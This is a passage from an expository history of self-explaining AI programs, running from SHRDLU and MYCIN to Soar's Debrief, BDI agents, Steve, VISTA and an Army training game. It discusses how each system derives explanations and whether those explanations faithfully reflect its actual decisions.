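# Self-explaining agents, from Soar debriefing to explainable BDI agents

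## How a program can explain its own actions

A self-explaining agent is a computer program that takes actions, such as flying a simulated aircraft or steering a robot, and can answer questions about why it took them. It bases its answers on its own goals, stored information and past decisions. Researchers have built such agents for practical reasons since the early 1990s, at first for military simulations and later for training games, robots and health assistants. For example, an officer who must judge whether a simulated pilot behaves like a real one learns little from watching where it flies, and a doctor who is responsible for a treatment wants to know what the advice is based on. Testing whether the stated reason actually produced the action is harder than getting the agent to state one.

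### SHRDLU and the climb through goals

By 1971 Terry Winograd, at MIT, had written SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks around a simulated table and conversed about them in typed English. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a conversation in which a person has the program stack up three blocks and later asks why it picked up a green pyramid along the way. "To get rid of it," the program answers. The person keeps asking why. The program answers that it got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, cleaned off the red cube to put it on a large green cube, and did that to stack up the three blocks. When the person asks why it did that, the program answers "because you asked me to."

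SHRDLU can explain its actions because they are procedures that call other procedures. Suppose the program is holding block B2 and has to grasp B1. Because the hand is full, the grasping procedure calls one for getting rid of B2, which calls one for putting B2 on the table, which calls one that works out where the hand must go and moves it. To answer "why did you put B2 on the table?", the program looks up the goal that called this step and prints "to get rid of it". If asked "why" again, it moves up one more goal, to grasping B1. To answer a "how" question, it lists the subgoals that a goal called directly. SHRDLU keeps selected parts of this tree of goals in memory because the questions come after the work is done.

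In the abstract of *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, Winograd (1971) credited the program with "a simple model of its own mentality". The phrase overstates what is only a list of procedure calls, but the goals the program gives in its answers are the ones that drove the hand. The program can also use this record to handle loaded questions. If the person asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it finds no such event and prints that it cannot explain an event that did not happen.

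SHRDLU can report which goal called which, but not why its procedures call those goals. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it prints that it doesn't know, and Winograd comments that the system cannot examine its own programs, even though these define what it can do. Tracing the goals also can't explain every choice. The command to stack the blocks allowed either a green cube or a pyramid, and the goals don't show why SHRDLU chose the cube, because both choices serve the same goal.

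### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

A group at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules and worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish the organism's identity, turned the conditions of those rules into subgoals, and asked the doctor when it needed a fact.

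In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. Because "why" could mean several things, MYCIN first states how it interprets the word, then prints its goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the rule it is applying. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). Under rule 37, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

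A second WHY moves up one goal, to the identity of the organism, and brings up rule 3. HOW moves down, so when the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program cites rule 27. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN draws these answers from a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node holds a goal and shows how the program pursued it, by asking the user or by trying rules. For each rule tried, it also records whether the rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed. MYCIN uses the recorded failures to answer some "why not" questions as well. It finds the rules that would have led to the missing conclusion and prints what blocked them. Translating the rules into English was fairly easy because the programmers built them all from 60 primitives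 and wrote a template for each.

WHY began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work by members of the group, recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule as LISP code. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realized that an English version would help justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis later changed RULE to WHY, and added the history tree and HOW. Almost ten years later, the group surveyed 200 physicians and found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for a clinical consultation program.

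To explain where a line of questioning would lead, MYCIN's explanation routines needed some knowledge of how the rule interpreter worked, in addition to the record. The programmers wrote that knowledge into the routines by hand, and no routine read the interpreter's code. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN would have kept describing the old procedure.

### What a rule trace leaves out

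Scott and colleagues wrote that printing a rule is enough to explain an action if the rule adequately shows why the program took it. Critics thought that rules often failed to show this. In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) cites Davis (who had built WHY), William Clancey, and William Swartout and Johanna Moore for the complaint that explanations made from rule traces contain too much implementation detail and too little about the subject matter and the reasons for the program's design.

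In a typical run of TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot that Johnson worked with, more than 6,000 rules fire, and a list of them would bury the few that a questioner cares about. A programmer can filter out the excess detail, but the missing rationale is a worse problem because filtering can't supply what the rules never contained. Rule 37, for example, links an infection from outside hospital to the Enterobacteriaceae without giving the medical reason. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that rules like this are a procedural form of underlying models of disease, and that only an appeal to those models can support them. A practising doctor may be able to fill in the reason from memory, but a student can't, so the omission matters most in teaching.

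The trace is still accurate. MYCIN did ask its fifteenth question because rule 37 needed the answer. But a person who asks "why?" may want to know why the step is a good one, and the trace only covers what the program did. Some researchers therefore wrote the strategy and subject knowledge into the program explicitly, for instance as "metarules", rules about how to use the other rules. Johnson doubted that this would work for a simulated pilot. Such a pilot has to perceive, plan and react under severe time pressure, and researchers were still working out how to represent its tactics.

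### One decision in Soar

Military users already routinely asked for reasons. In an after-action review, participants go over an exercise to find out what happened and why. Johnson describes a similar practice after each mission, in which the pilot recounts the engagement, explains the key decisions, and justifies judgements such as treating an unknown aircraft as a threat. A simulated pilot that could answer the same questions would be easier to check and more useful to trainees.

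TacAir-Soar is written in Soar, a cognitive architecture, meaning a general framework for problem solving that also serves as a theory of human thinking. The agent's *state* is a set of attributes and values in its working memory. For example, the state may record that a hostile aircraft is on the radar, and that the agent is on course to intercept it but still too far away to shoot. Rules match against this state and propose *operators*, Soar's units of decision or action. If Soar selects the operator "employ missile" while the target is out of range, the agent cannot carry it out yet. Soar treats this as an *impasse* and sets up a subgoal, where further rules propose a new operator, "reach the launch region". That operator may also lead to an impasse, and the process repeats until Soar selects an operator it can apply directly, such as a turn to a new heading.

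So far this resembles SHRDLU's stack of goals, but Soar also learns. When the work inside a subgoal produces a result, Soar saves it as a new rule, which its developers call a *chunk*. The chunk's conditions are the features of the outer state that the result depended on, and its action is the result. The next time these features occur together, the chunk fires at once, so no impasse arises and Soar skips the intermediate steps.

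A chunk leaves out the implementation detail that made rule traces poor explanations, but a Soar program cannot inspect its own rules, including chunks. Johnson notes that Soar's designers chose this limit to reflect the difficulty people have in examining their own memory. A Soar agent therefore cannot explain a decision by printing the rule, as MYCIN did, so explaining it requires another way to find out which features of the state mattered.

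### One cycle of a BDI agent

BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In a program, all three are data structures; a belief, for example, is an entry in a store. Programmers write such agents in languages like AgentSpeak, Jason and GOAL. Besides beliefs and goals, they give the agent a *plan library*, a set of ready-made plans. Each plan has a trigger (the goal or event it responds to) and a condition that must hold before the agent can use it.

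For example, a delivery robot in an office building might gain the belief that there is a parcel at the front desk when the desk registers one for room 312. This belief gives rise to the goal that the parcel be in room 312. The robot searches its library for plans triggered by this goal and finds two. The first is to take the lift, on condition that the lift works. The second is to hand the parcel to the porter, on condition that the porter is on duty. The robot checks these conditions against its beliefs and finds that the lift is out of order and the porter is on duty, so only the handover plan qualifies. It adopts this plan as an intention, which means that it is committed to the plan and carries it out step by step over the following cycles, unless a step fails or the goal lapses.

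A *goal-plan tree* shows the same material as a diagram. The robot's goal, having the parcel in room 312, is at the top. Below it are the two alternatives, "take the lift" and "use the porter", each with its condition. The actions for each alternative are listed under it. To take the lift, the robot calls it, rides to the third floor and drives to the room. To use the porter, it drives to the porter's desk, hands over the parcel and asks for delivery. (Trees in working systems are often deeper and have more kinds of node.) To answer "why did you drive to the porter's desk?", the program can climb the tree, as SHRDLU did, and report the goal. It can also answer "why didn't you take the lift?" by finding the condition that ruled out that alternative. SHRDLU could not answer this sort of question by climbing its tree.

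### Why designers expected people to like such answers

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour in everyday life. He found that they give causes for unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze or a stumble, but mostly explain deliberate acts by giving the person's *reasons*. These reasons are beliefs, desires or valuings. A valuing expresses what the person likes or prefers, as in "she took the train because she prefers it to driving".

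Designers of BDI agents saw an opportunity in this, because their programs already contained things called beliefs and goals and chose actions by consulting them. In their review of the field, *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a boy who opened the window "because he believed someone was outside", or because he wanted to see who it was. They write that generating such sentences is straightforward in a BDI agent. The program keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm picks out the beliefs and goals behind an action. The algorithm still has to choose among them, since not every belief that played a part is worth mentioning.

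The match does not extend to valuings. Suppose that the lift works and the porter is also on duty. Both plans now qualify, and the robot takes the lift because its programmer listed that plan first. The programmer may well have had a preference, perhaps not to bother the porter, but the robot stores only the order of the plans, so it cannot report a valuing unless someone also records the preference.

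Malle's finding concerns the explanations that people give each other and accept. It gives designers good reason to expect that users will find a sentence about beliefs and goals natural, but it is not evidence that the sentence correctly describes what happened inside a particular machine.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it states what actually produced the action, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces or satisfies a person, whether or not it is faithful.

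In a variant of the broken-lift example, the programmer lists the porter plan first, and the robot takes the first plan whose condition holds. The porter is on duty, so the robot hands over the parcel without checking the lift. When somebody asks why, a routine that looks for a good reason finds "lift out of order" among the robot's beliefs and prints "I gave it to the porter because the lift was out of order." The lift is out of order, so this satisfies everybody at the front desk, but the explanation is wrong because the robot would have done the same with a working lift. A faithful explanation would be "Because the porter plan comes first in my list and the porter was on duty," though few people at the desk would like it.

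Rerunning the robot's decision with the belief about the lift reversed would detect the error, but a survey asking the people at the desk how much they liked the answer would not. Sado and colleagues point out that post-hoc techniques can produce an explanation after the event without following the reasoning that led to the decision. They also report that Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict what a system would do next, and found that the explanations users rated as good were not the same as the ones that helped.

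### Where the answers come from

How easily an explanation can go wrong in this way depends on its source, and self-explaining agents have used three.

SHRDLU and MYCIN explained their actions by reading a trace. Each program recorded its goals and decisions as it worked and looked them up when somebody asked. Such an explanation can be wrong if the record is incomplete. If the log holds every belief the robot had but not which of them it checked, the routine that blamed the lift can still give the wrong reason, even if every entry it quotes is true.

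Replaying a decision means putting the agent back in the situation it was in and letting it decide again, perhaps with something changed. Debrief, the part of TacAir-Soar that explains the simulated pilot's actions, re-runs the pilot's decisions in this way. Replay directly tests whether a feature of the situation made a difference, but it requires an accurate memory of that situation and a decision process that behaves the same way both times.

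An agent that consults a separate explanation model looks up the answer in a description of its behaviour that somebody wrote or imported to explain it. Johnson mentions an early example, Michael Wick and William Thompson's REX (1989), which required its developers to create a second knowledge base for explanations. Such a model can hold the rationale that rule traces lack, in words that suit the audience. However, it is also the source with the weakest tie to the action, because a programmer can change the agent's code without updating the explanatory text.

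## Debrief, a simulated fighter pilot that re-runs its decisions

In the early 1990s the US military was planning a simulated battle for 1997 with about 50,000 aircraft, vehicles and other units on one computer network. Cost limited the human participants to about 1,000, so programs had to control the rest. Existing programs could drive from point to point or engage an enemy, but a human controller had to handle anything more complicated. They also made poor opponents. Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993) write in *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* that trainees quickly recognize an automated pilot and exploit its known weaknesses.

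Jones and colleagues wanted a pilot whose program contained the reasons for its tactics. They wrote this pilot, a forerunner of TacAir-Soar, in Soar. When closing in on a target, for example, a fighter keeps to one side of the target's line of flight instead of heading straight for it. A simple program could follow this as a fixed instruction, but their program also included the reason, which is that the fighter needs room to turn in behind the target if its longer-range missiles miss. They thought such an agent might be able to explain its decisions, and planned to add this ability later.

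In 1994 Johnson presented Debrief, which explains the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot. Watching a simulated pilot is a poor way to check it, because its behaviour depends on how it assesses the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. On a map, a pilot that holds its fire because the target is out of range looks the same as one that has not yet identified the target.

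### Questioning the pilot

In Johnson's sample mission, the agent flies a patrol loop and picks up a "bogey", an unknown aircraft, on its radar. An E2C, a plane that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The agent closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol.

Afterwards, a user can question the agent through a window by picking a type of question from a list and pointing to the event or statement it concerns. In the sample dialogue, the user picks "Describe-Event" and points to the whole mission, and Debrief prints a summary in short sentences. The user then selects one of them, "I started using my weapons," and picks "Explain-Action".

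Debrief answers that the agent started using its weapons because it had selected the intercept geometry (the path for approaching the bogey) and because of several other facts, including that "ROE was achieved". ROE stands for rules of engagement, the conditions under which a fighter may attack. Debrief also says that in a slightly different situation, the agent might have flown toward the bogey and reduced the distance.

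The user then asks about the rules of engagement. Debrief gives three factors: the agent knew the bogey was hostile, it had identified the bogey electronically, and the E2C had confirmed the identification. An instructor can compare this list with the actual rules.

### Recovering the situation

To re-run a decision, Debrief needs the situation in which the agent made it. Soar did not come with a memory for past episodes in 1994, so Johnson had to build one. (It does now. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists episodic memory, a store of the agent's experiences, among the architecture's three long-term memories.)

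A developer first writes a specification of the agent's working memory. It lists the state attributes relevant to explanations and, for each one, the kind of value it takes, how many values it can have at once, and how those values may change while the agent works. The developer also marks the operators whose selection Debrief should be able to explain. The specification does not have to cover how the agent uses the attributes to make decisions, because Debrief finds that out by experiment.

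During the mission, each time the agent applies a marked operator, Debrief adds the event to a list and records every attribute value that has changed since the last listed event. It turns these changes into chunks (rules that Soar learns) that link the event to the values that held at the time. Debrief can then delete the changes from working memory. A typical mission produces several hundred of these chunks, far fewer than the number of entries in a full trace of the rules that fired.

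When the user asks about an event, Debrief rebuilds the state one attribute at a time. It proposes values the attribute could have had, and the chunk from the mission fires when it proposes the right one, much as a witness who can't describe a face may still recognize it in a line-up. Debrief assembles these values into a copy of the old state and saves the copy as another chunk in case the user asks about the event again.

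### The first replay

Before it changes anything, Debrief checks that the agent would make the same decision again. The event in the sample dialogue is the start of an operator called Employ-Weapons, which the agent selected during an intercept. Debrief sets up a separate copy of the intercept task, gives it the recalled state, and disconnects it from the agent's sensors and effectors, so that it receives no radar signals from the flight simulator and fires no missiles there. TacAir-Soar's own rules then run on the copied state, while additional rules detect which operator they select. Johnson calls this a mental simulation.

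Debrief sorts operators into three categories. Perceptions register something from outside, conclusions infer something about the situation, and actions affect the world. Employ-Weapons is an action. If the agent selects a conclusion first, Debrief lets the simulation continue, since the agent may still select Employ-Weapons. If the agent selects a different action, Debrief stops the simulation and records that action. In the sample case, the agent selects Employ-Weapons at once, so the check succeeds.

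The check can fail because Debrief saves the state only after the agent has selected the operator. By then, the operator may have changed the state so that the operator no longer applies. Debrief then also recalls the previous state and tries to find a mixture of the two in which the agent would select the operator. The explanation is then about a situation Debrief has pieced together to produce the right decision, which the agent may never have been in exactly.

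The check also helps catch omissions in the specification. If the developer left out an attribute that the decision depended on, the copied state will lack it too, and the agent should fail to repeat its choice. Without the first replay, Debrief could explain the decision using only the remaining attributes.

### Deleting one attribute at a time

Next, Debrief deletes an attribute from the recalled state and lets the agent decide again. Write D(s) for the operator that the agent selects in state s, counting only operators of the same category as the one in question. Write s − a for the same state without attribute a. Attribute a matters in state s if

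D(s − a) ≠ D(s).

Debrief includes an attribute in its explanation if the attribute passes this test. The parcel robot's belief about the broken lift fails the test when the porter plan comes first in the robot's list.

If an attribute's value is an object with its own attributes, Debrief first deletes the whole object. It then deletes the object's attributes one by one, but only if the first deletion changed the decision. The Employ-Weapons case takes seven simulations of altered states. Two show that the bogey is relevant, and the other five show which of its attributes are.

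The rule that Soar learned from a successful replay indicates what this search finds. According to that chunk, Employ-Weapons is applicable during an intercept if

- the bogey is the primary threat,
- the agent has contact with it,
- the agent knows it to be hostile,
- the rules of engagement allow an attack, and
- the agent has selected the intercept geometry.

Like any chunk, it leaves out the steps by which TacAir-Soar's rules arrive at the choice.

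Seven simulations are few for a state as large as a pilot's. Debrief needs so few partly because it tests objects before their attributes. Suppose a state holds 20 objects with 10 attributes each, and only one object matters. Testing every attribute would take 200 simulations, but testing the 20 objects and then the 10 attributes of the relevant one takes 30. Chunking avoids most of the remaining simulations. If Debrief deletes something that the chunk doesn't mention, such as the agent's own heading, the chunk still matches the altered state and immediately returns the result that Employ-Weapons applies. Soar starts a simulation only when it reaches an impasse, so it doesn't run one here. A simulation runs only when a deletion stops every chunk learned so far from matching, so nearly every simulation finds an attribute that matters.

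Debrief also uses the deletions to find alternatives. When the agent selects a different operator in an altered state, Debrief treats that operator as something the agent might have done instead, and analyses it in the same way to find out what it would have depended on. This is how it can mention flying toward the bogey. It finds only the alternatives that a single deletion produces, which may not include the one the user had in mind.

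The test shows that a piece of information mattered, but not always how. Deleting the fact that the bogey is hostile leaves a bogey of unknown intention, which is different from a friendly one. If the agent fires because the range has dropped below some limit, deleting the range shows that the agent needed it but doesn't reveal the limit. A program would have to try other values to find it.

### Why Debrief experiments on itself

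Debrief runs experiments because a Soar program cannot read its own chunks, even though the conditions of the chunk from the first replay already contain the answer. Debrief presents the chunk with one altered state after another and observes when it stops firing. Johnson therefore did not consider this restriction on reading chunks a serious problem.

The mission records cannot replace the experiments either. They contain everything in the specification that was true when the agent started using its weapons, including its speed, altitude and number of missiles left. Unlike MYCIN's history tree, they don't show which of these facts the decision depended on.

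Unlike a separate explanation model such as REX, Debrief tests the same rules that flew the aircraft. If a programmer changes the tactics, a new replay reflects the change and nobody has to rewrite the explanations. Johnson compares Debrief with programs that learn about the outside world by experimenting, some of which design each experiment carefully because a bad one can do harm or have lasting effects. Debrief needs less care because its simulated decisions are cut off from the aircraft and can't do any damage.

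### Explaining a belief

The answer about the rules of engagement explains a belief, and Debrief must find the decision behind a belief before it can test anything. It searches backwards through its memory for the nearest state in which the agent came to hold the belief, then looks up the operator the agent was applying at that point. For "ROE was achieved", that operator is ROE-Achieved.

Debrief must then establish that the operator produced the belief. An agent normally has no reason to conclude something it already believes, so if the operator becomes applicable only after Debrief removes the belief from the recalled state, Debrief treats the operator as responsible. ROE-Achieved meets this condition. Otherwise, Debrief removes the belief, reruns the simulation and checks whether the operator restores it. If it does, Johnson writes, the operator is "probably responsible for the belief".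 The "probably" seems right, because another operator might have produced the same belief at the time. Once Debrief has identified the operator, it deletes attributes as before, which yields the three facts about the bogey's identity.

A user can keep asking in this way, going from an action to the assessment behind it, and then to what the agent saw or heard. This suits an officer who wants to know whether the pilot had good grounds for calling an aircraft a threat. In SHRDLU, by contrast, repeated "why" questions led from actions to goals.

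### Answers from learned chunks

When Debrief finishes an analysis, Soar saves the results as more chunks. One kind lists the features that mattered to a decision. The other records an operator the agent might have selected instead and the state in which it would have done so. If the user later asks about another Employ-Weapons event in a similar situation, these chunks fire and Debrief can answer with few or no new simulations.

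Johnson presents this as a strength. He writes that, over time, Debrief builds an abstract model of its domain that associates decisions with their reasons and alternatives. He reports that the chunks make explanations faster within a single mission, and leaves measuring how much carries over between missions to future experiments.

Answering from a learned chunk is faster, but it doesn't test the decision that the user asked about. The chunk resembles a separate explanation model, except that Debrief has built it from experience. If a developer changes the tactics so that the pilot also needs clearance from the E2C before it fires, a new replay would show that the clearance mattered. A chunk from before the change would still match, because all the old conditions still hold, and Debrief would give the old list without the clearance. A developer can prevent this by deleting the chunks whenever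 the agent's rules change, or can check some of the answers by forcing a replay. But a user can't tell from the screen whether an answer came from a replay or a chunk.

Even if nobody changes the agent, a chunk retains any errors in the analysis that produced it. If that analysis missed a factor, Debrief will respond more quickly in similar cases but leave out the same factor every time.

### What the test can miss

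Johnson acknowledges that the analysis falls short when an agent acts because something is absent. If a pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is near the target, for instance, the state has no attribute for Debrief to delete. Chunking has a related problem. Soar cannot always trace a result back through a rule condition that requires something to be absent, so the chunk, and therefore the explanation, may omit that condition.

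Soar developers' standard workaround was to store absence as an explicit value such as "unknown". In the example, the pilot's state would have an entry for friendly aircraft near the target, with a value meaning "none". Debrief can delete this entry like any other and observe the effect. But this only works for absences that a developer anticipated, so it can miss the unexpected reasons that someone checking an agent would want to find.

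The agent can also restore attributes that Debrief has deleted. Suppose Debrief deletes the fact that the rules of engagement allow an attack. The evidence about the bogey is still in the state, so the agent may select ROE-Achieved and draw the same conclusion again. Because ROE-Achieved is not an action, the simulation would continue, the agent would select Employ-Weapons, and the rules of engagement would wrongly appear irrelevant. Debrief therefore has to detect operators that restore what it removed.

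Other deletions leave the agent in an incoherent state, and it reaches an impasse. Impasses are a normal part of how Soar solves problems, so Debrief has to distinguish ordinary ones from those caused by an incoherent state. More generally, an agent's choice in an impossible situation may reveal little about its choice in the real one. Deleting one attribute at a time also misses any factor whose absence another would have made up for.

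The formula also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same state. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, who built a later explanation system for TacAir-Soar, reported in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006) that behaviour in the military simulation they used was hard to reproduce from one run to the next, partly because of timing and partly because of the agents' preferences. Debrief disconnects the agent from the simulator, which should remove much of the timing problem. But if an agent chooses at random between two equally good operators, a replay may come out differently, and Debrief would wrongly identify the attribute it had just deleted as the cause. Repeating each replay several times would reveal this error but require more simulations.

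### What the pilots thought of it

Debrief consists of more than 1,700 rules, and a typical session adds between 500 and 1,000 chunks. It can describe or explain 66 types of event, using a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. It covers a range of fights between one fighter and one or two opponents. The rules form thirteen problem spaces, each a set of states and operators for one kind of task. Only four of these work out the reasons for actions and beliefs. The others take in questions, recall events, prepare the presentation and control the overall process.

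Johnson had fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve try the explanations in formative evaluations, which are done during development to find out what to improve. He reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for validating the agent's performance and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question statements in Debrief's explanations, so Johnson added the question type for beliefs. The system's English was its weakest part, but this did not much bother the pilots, who wanted to understand how the agent reasoned.

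The paper does not report scores, the number of pilots, or the questions they answered. The pilots' responses are still good evidence that experts valued this kind of answer, and the request for explanations of beliefs is a concrete result. The pilots were well qualified to judge whether the listed factors made tactical sense, but they could not tell from the screen whether those factors had produced the decision. The evidence for that comes from the replays, and Johnson did not report an independent check, such as planting a known fault in the agent and seeing whether Debrief exposed it.

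### Does the technique need Soar?

Johnson wrote Debrief to be domain-independent, and planned to add it to REACT, an assistant for the operators of NASA's Deep Space Network ground stations. He states that its techniques are not specific to Soar, although they take advantage of some of Soar's features. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) disagree, writing in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* that Debrief is not directly applicable to systems that are not based on Soar, because it uses Soar mechanisms such as chunking. They borrowed the idea of recording an agent's behaviour and examining the record in the after-action review, but their program, for an Army training game, runs no "what if" simulations.

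The deletion test needs a state that can be recovered, a decision procedure that can run on a copy of that state without affecting the world, and attributes that can be removed separately. None of these is specific to Soar. Johnson's implementation of Debrief also uses chunks to store the episodes, avoid useless simulations and remember results, and a programmer working in another language would need other ways to do all three. For a different kind of agent, the hardest requirement to meet is probably a decision procedure that can run on a copy of the state. Soar keeps each task in an explicit problem space that Debrief can copy and run separately, but a program that spreads its decisions over many functions and timers may have nothing comparable to copy.

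### Steve and the purpose of a step

Johnson's next well-known agent, Steve (Soar Training Expert for Virtual Environments), explained itself differently. *Animated Agents for Procedural Training in Virtual Reality* (Rickel and Johnson, 1999) describes Steve as an animated figure that shares a three-dimensional model of a workplace with a student and helps the student learn physical tasks. Steve's subjects included the high-pressure air compressor on US Navy ships. According to *Intelligent Virtual Agents for Education and Training*, Steve demonstrates a procedure while describing its objectives and actions aloud. It can also watch the student practise and help when necessary.

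Computer Graphics World (2001) reported that a student can ask Steve "What should I do next?" and "Why?" Steve constantly monitors the virtual world and keeps a plan for finishing the task, which it revises when something unexpected happens. It answers "Why?" from the plan's causal links, which record that one step brings about a condition required by a later step or by the task as a whole. For example, if opening a valve makes it possible to start a machine, a link connects the two steps, and Steve can tell the student to open the valve so that the machine will start.

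Debrief lists the facts that led the agent to start using its weapons, whereas a causal link gives the purpose of a step. A student who is learning a procedure mostly needs the purpose. Looking up a link also requires no simulation or memory of past states. The answer's faithfulness depends on whether the program also uses the links to choose its next step. If it does, the answer reports part of the real decision. If a course author wrote the links only for the explanations, they could be wrong without affecting the demonstration.

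Correct causal links can also produce odd answers. In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz criticize robots that explain each step this way, because the links do not distinguish an action that enables another from one that requires another. For example, a robot might open a cupboard, take out a cup and close the cupboard. Only an open cupboard can be closed, so a causal link connects the opening to the closing, and a program that follows it could print "I opened the cupboard so that I could close it." The link is correct, but nobody would accept it as the reason. Lindner and Olz propose an extension that adds the missing distinction.

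### VISTA and the separate explanation agent

Taylor and colleagues at Soar Technology returned to the simulated fighter pilot and generated its explanations outside the agent. They objected that Debrief was tightly coupled to the agent and hindered its performance, but they gave no measurements. Debrief runs its simulations after the mission, so any slowdown in flight would have to come from recording events and states. The team also wanted a system that would work with agents built on other architectures.

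They extended VISTA, an existing toolkit for displaying what an agent is doing, with a second program called the explanation agent. This program combines a trace of the pilot's behaviour with several bodies of knowledge that developers write for it. One contains facts about the domain, such as the maximum range of a Sparrow missile. Another covers the pilot's design, including its goals, the preconditions of each goal and the reasons for organizing them this way. A third describes what is on the display.

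The user clicks on an object or a link, and VISTA offers only questions that fit the current moment. Clicking on an enemy aircraft brings up questions about its altitude or bearing. Clicking on a goal brings up a page with its purpose, the preconditions that led the agent to pursue it, the alternatives, and why the agent is not pursuing them. Taylor and colleagues took these question types from earlier research on what people ask, including a study of users of their own display. All questions are about the moment being shown, but the user can move back and forth through a recording and ask at any point.

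Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this separation leaves the explanation agent without direct access to the pilot's decisions, so it must reconstruct the situation from outside. Debrief can detect that a pilot ignores a fact it should have used, because deleting the fact does not change the decision. VISTA would take the fact's role from the design description, which may reflect what the developers intended rather than what they programmed.

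Taylor and colleagues tested the display with twelve people, six system testers and six knowledge engineers, who program such agents. Everyone read a description of a correct intercept and then watched three recordings. In one the pilot flew correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed. Half of each group used the full display, and the other half used a version without the agent's goals or the explanation pages.

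Most participants answered correctly when the pilot's decision was visible in how it flew. Those with the full display were better at describing decisions that were not visible, gave more accurate times and distances, and performed more consistently across the three recordings. This advantage matters most when a pilot does the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason, because its flying then shows little or no sign of the error.

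This is a more demanding test than asking pilots for their opinion, since the participants had to find real errors. But each combination of group and display had only three people, and Taylor and colleagues summarize the results without giving scores. The full display also showed the enemy's range and bearing and the mission's milestones, which the reduced one left out. Some of the advantage, particularly the more accurate distances, may have come from this extra information rather than the explanations.

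## Army training simulations that answer from stored logs

Full Spectrum Command is a computer game that trains US Army captains to command a company of light infantry. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California and the commercial game developer Quicksilver Software built it for the Army. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a virtual copy of an urban training site at Fort Benning in Georgia, where there can be up to 80 civilians and enemy fighters.

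During a mission, the player sees only what the captain could see from where he stands, which may be far from the fighting. When soldiers do something unexpected, the player cannot easily tell whether the order, the enemy or the program caused it. According to van Lent and colleagues, users of such simulations may feel that their orders make no difference, or may blame the program for failures their own orders caused. The developers therefore let the player question the soldiers after the mission.

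They called this feature "Explainable AI" (XAI). *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits van Lent and colleagues with coining the term. Van Lent co-wrote that paper, but Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, also gives the 2004 description of the game as its earliest citation for XAI. The term originally covered summarizing a mission, flagging its key events and explaining what the computer-controlled soldiers did. The name was new, but researchers had been writing programs that explain themselves for more than thirty years.

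### From an order to a soldier's movements

Before a mission, the player fills in an execution matrix, a table with a row for each platoon and a column for each phase of the plan. Each entry is a task, such as clearing a building. The program's Command AI breaks each task into smaller ones and divides the platoon into smaller units to carry them out.

Clearing a building has two subtasks, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. One squad, typically nine soldiers, secures the perimeter while the other squads form the assault unit. The assault is divided into one task per floor, and each floor task into one task per room. A fire team of four carries out each room task, and each soldier in the team receives orders to move to a particular position in the room.

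The program stores conditions for starting, completing and abandoning each task. For example, a unit that has lost too many soldiers abandons its task, takes cover and reports heavy casualties to the player.

A second part of the program, the Control AI, handles immediate reactions such as taking cover or returning fire. The simulation updates at least 30 times a second, so the Control AI has no time for complicated decisions. A soldier's action may therefore result from the player's order or from a reaction largely unrelated to that order.

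### Five questions about a platoon

While the mission runs, the program logs shots, new units, changes to units, new tasks and changes to tasks. The record of a shot includes the weapon, the range, the chance of a hit and the result. The record of a new task includes the unit that received it and the larger task it belongs to. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records.

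In the after-action review, the program reads through the log and marks key events on a time line, such as casualties, a unit's first contact with the enemy, and the start and end of each platoon's tasks. The player can replay the mission from above, stop at any moment and click on a soldier. A menu then offers five questions, all of them about the soldier's platoon:

- What is its mission?
- What is the status of the mission?
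- How is the platoon organized?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition does it have left?

Suppose the player asks about the mission of a platoon that is clearing a building. The program works through the log up to the chosen moment, finds the platoon's task and subtasks, and inserts them into a sentence template. It answers "2nd platoon's mission is clear building" and adds that the mission has two steps, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. Because the player picks questions from a fixed menu, the program never receives one it can't answer.

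None of the five questions is a "why" question. The log could support a simple one, because each task record includes the larger task it belongs to. A program could move up from task to larger task, as SHRDLU did, and answer that a squad is securing the perimeter because its platoon is clearing the building. The menu only lets the player move down the hierarchy, and only by one level. The answers can accurately describe what a platoon was doing, but they contain little about what caused it.

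### The squad explanations that the developers removed

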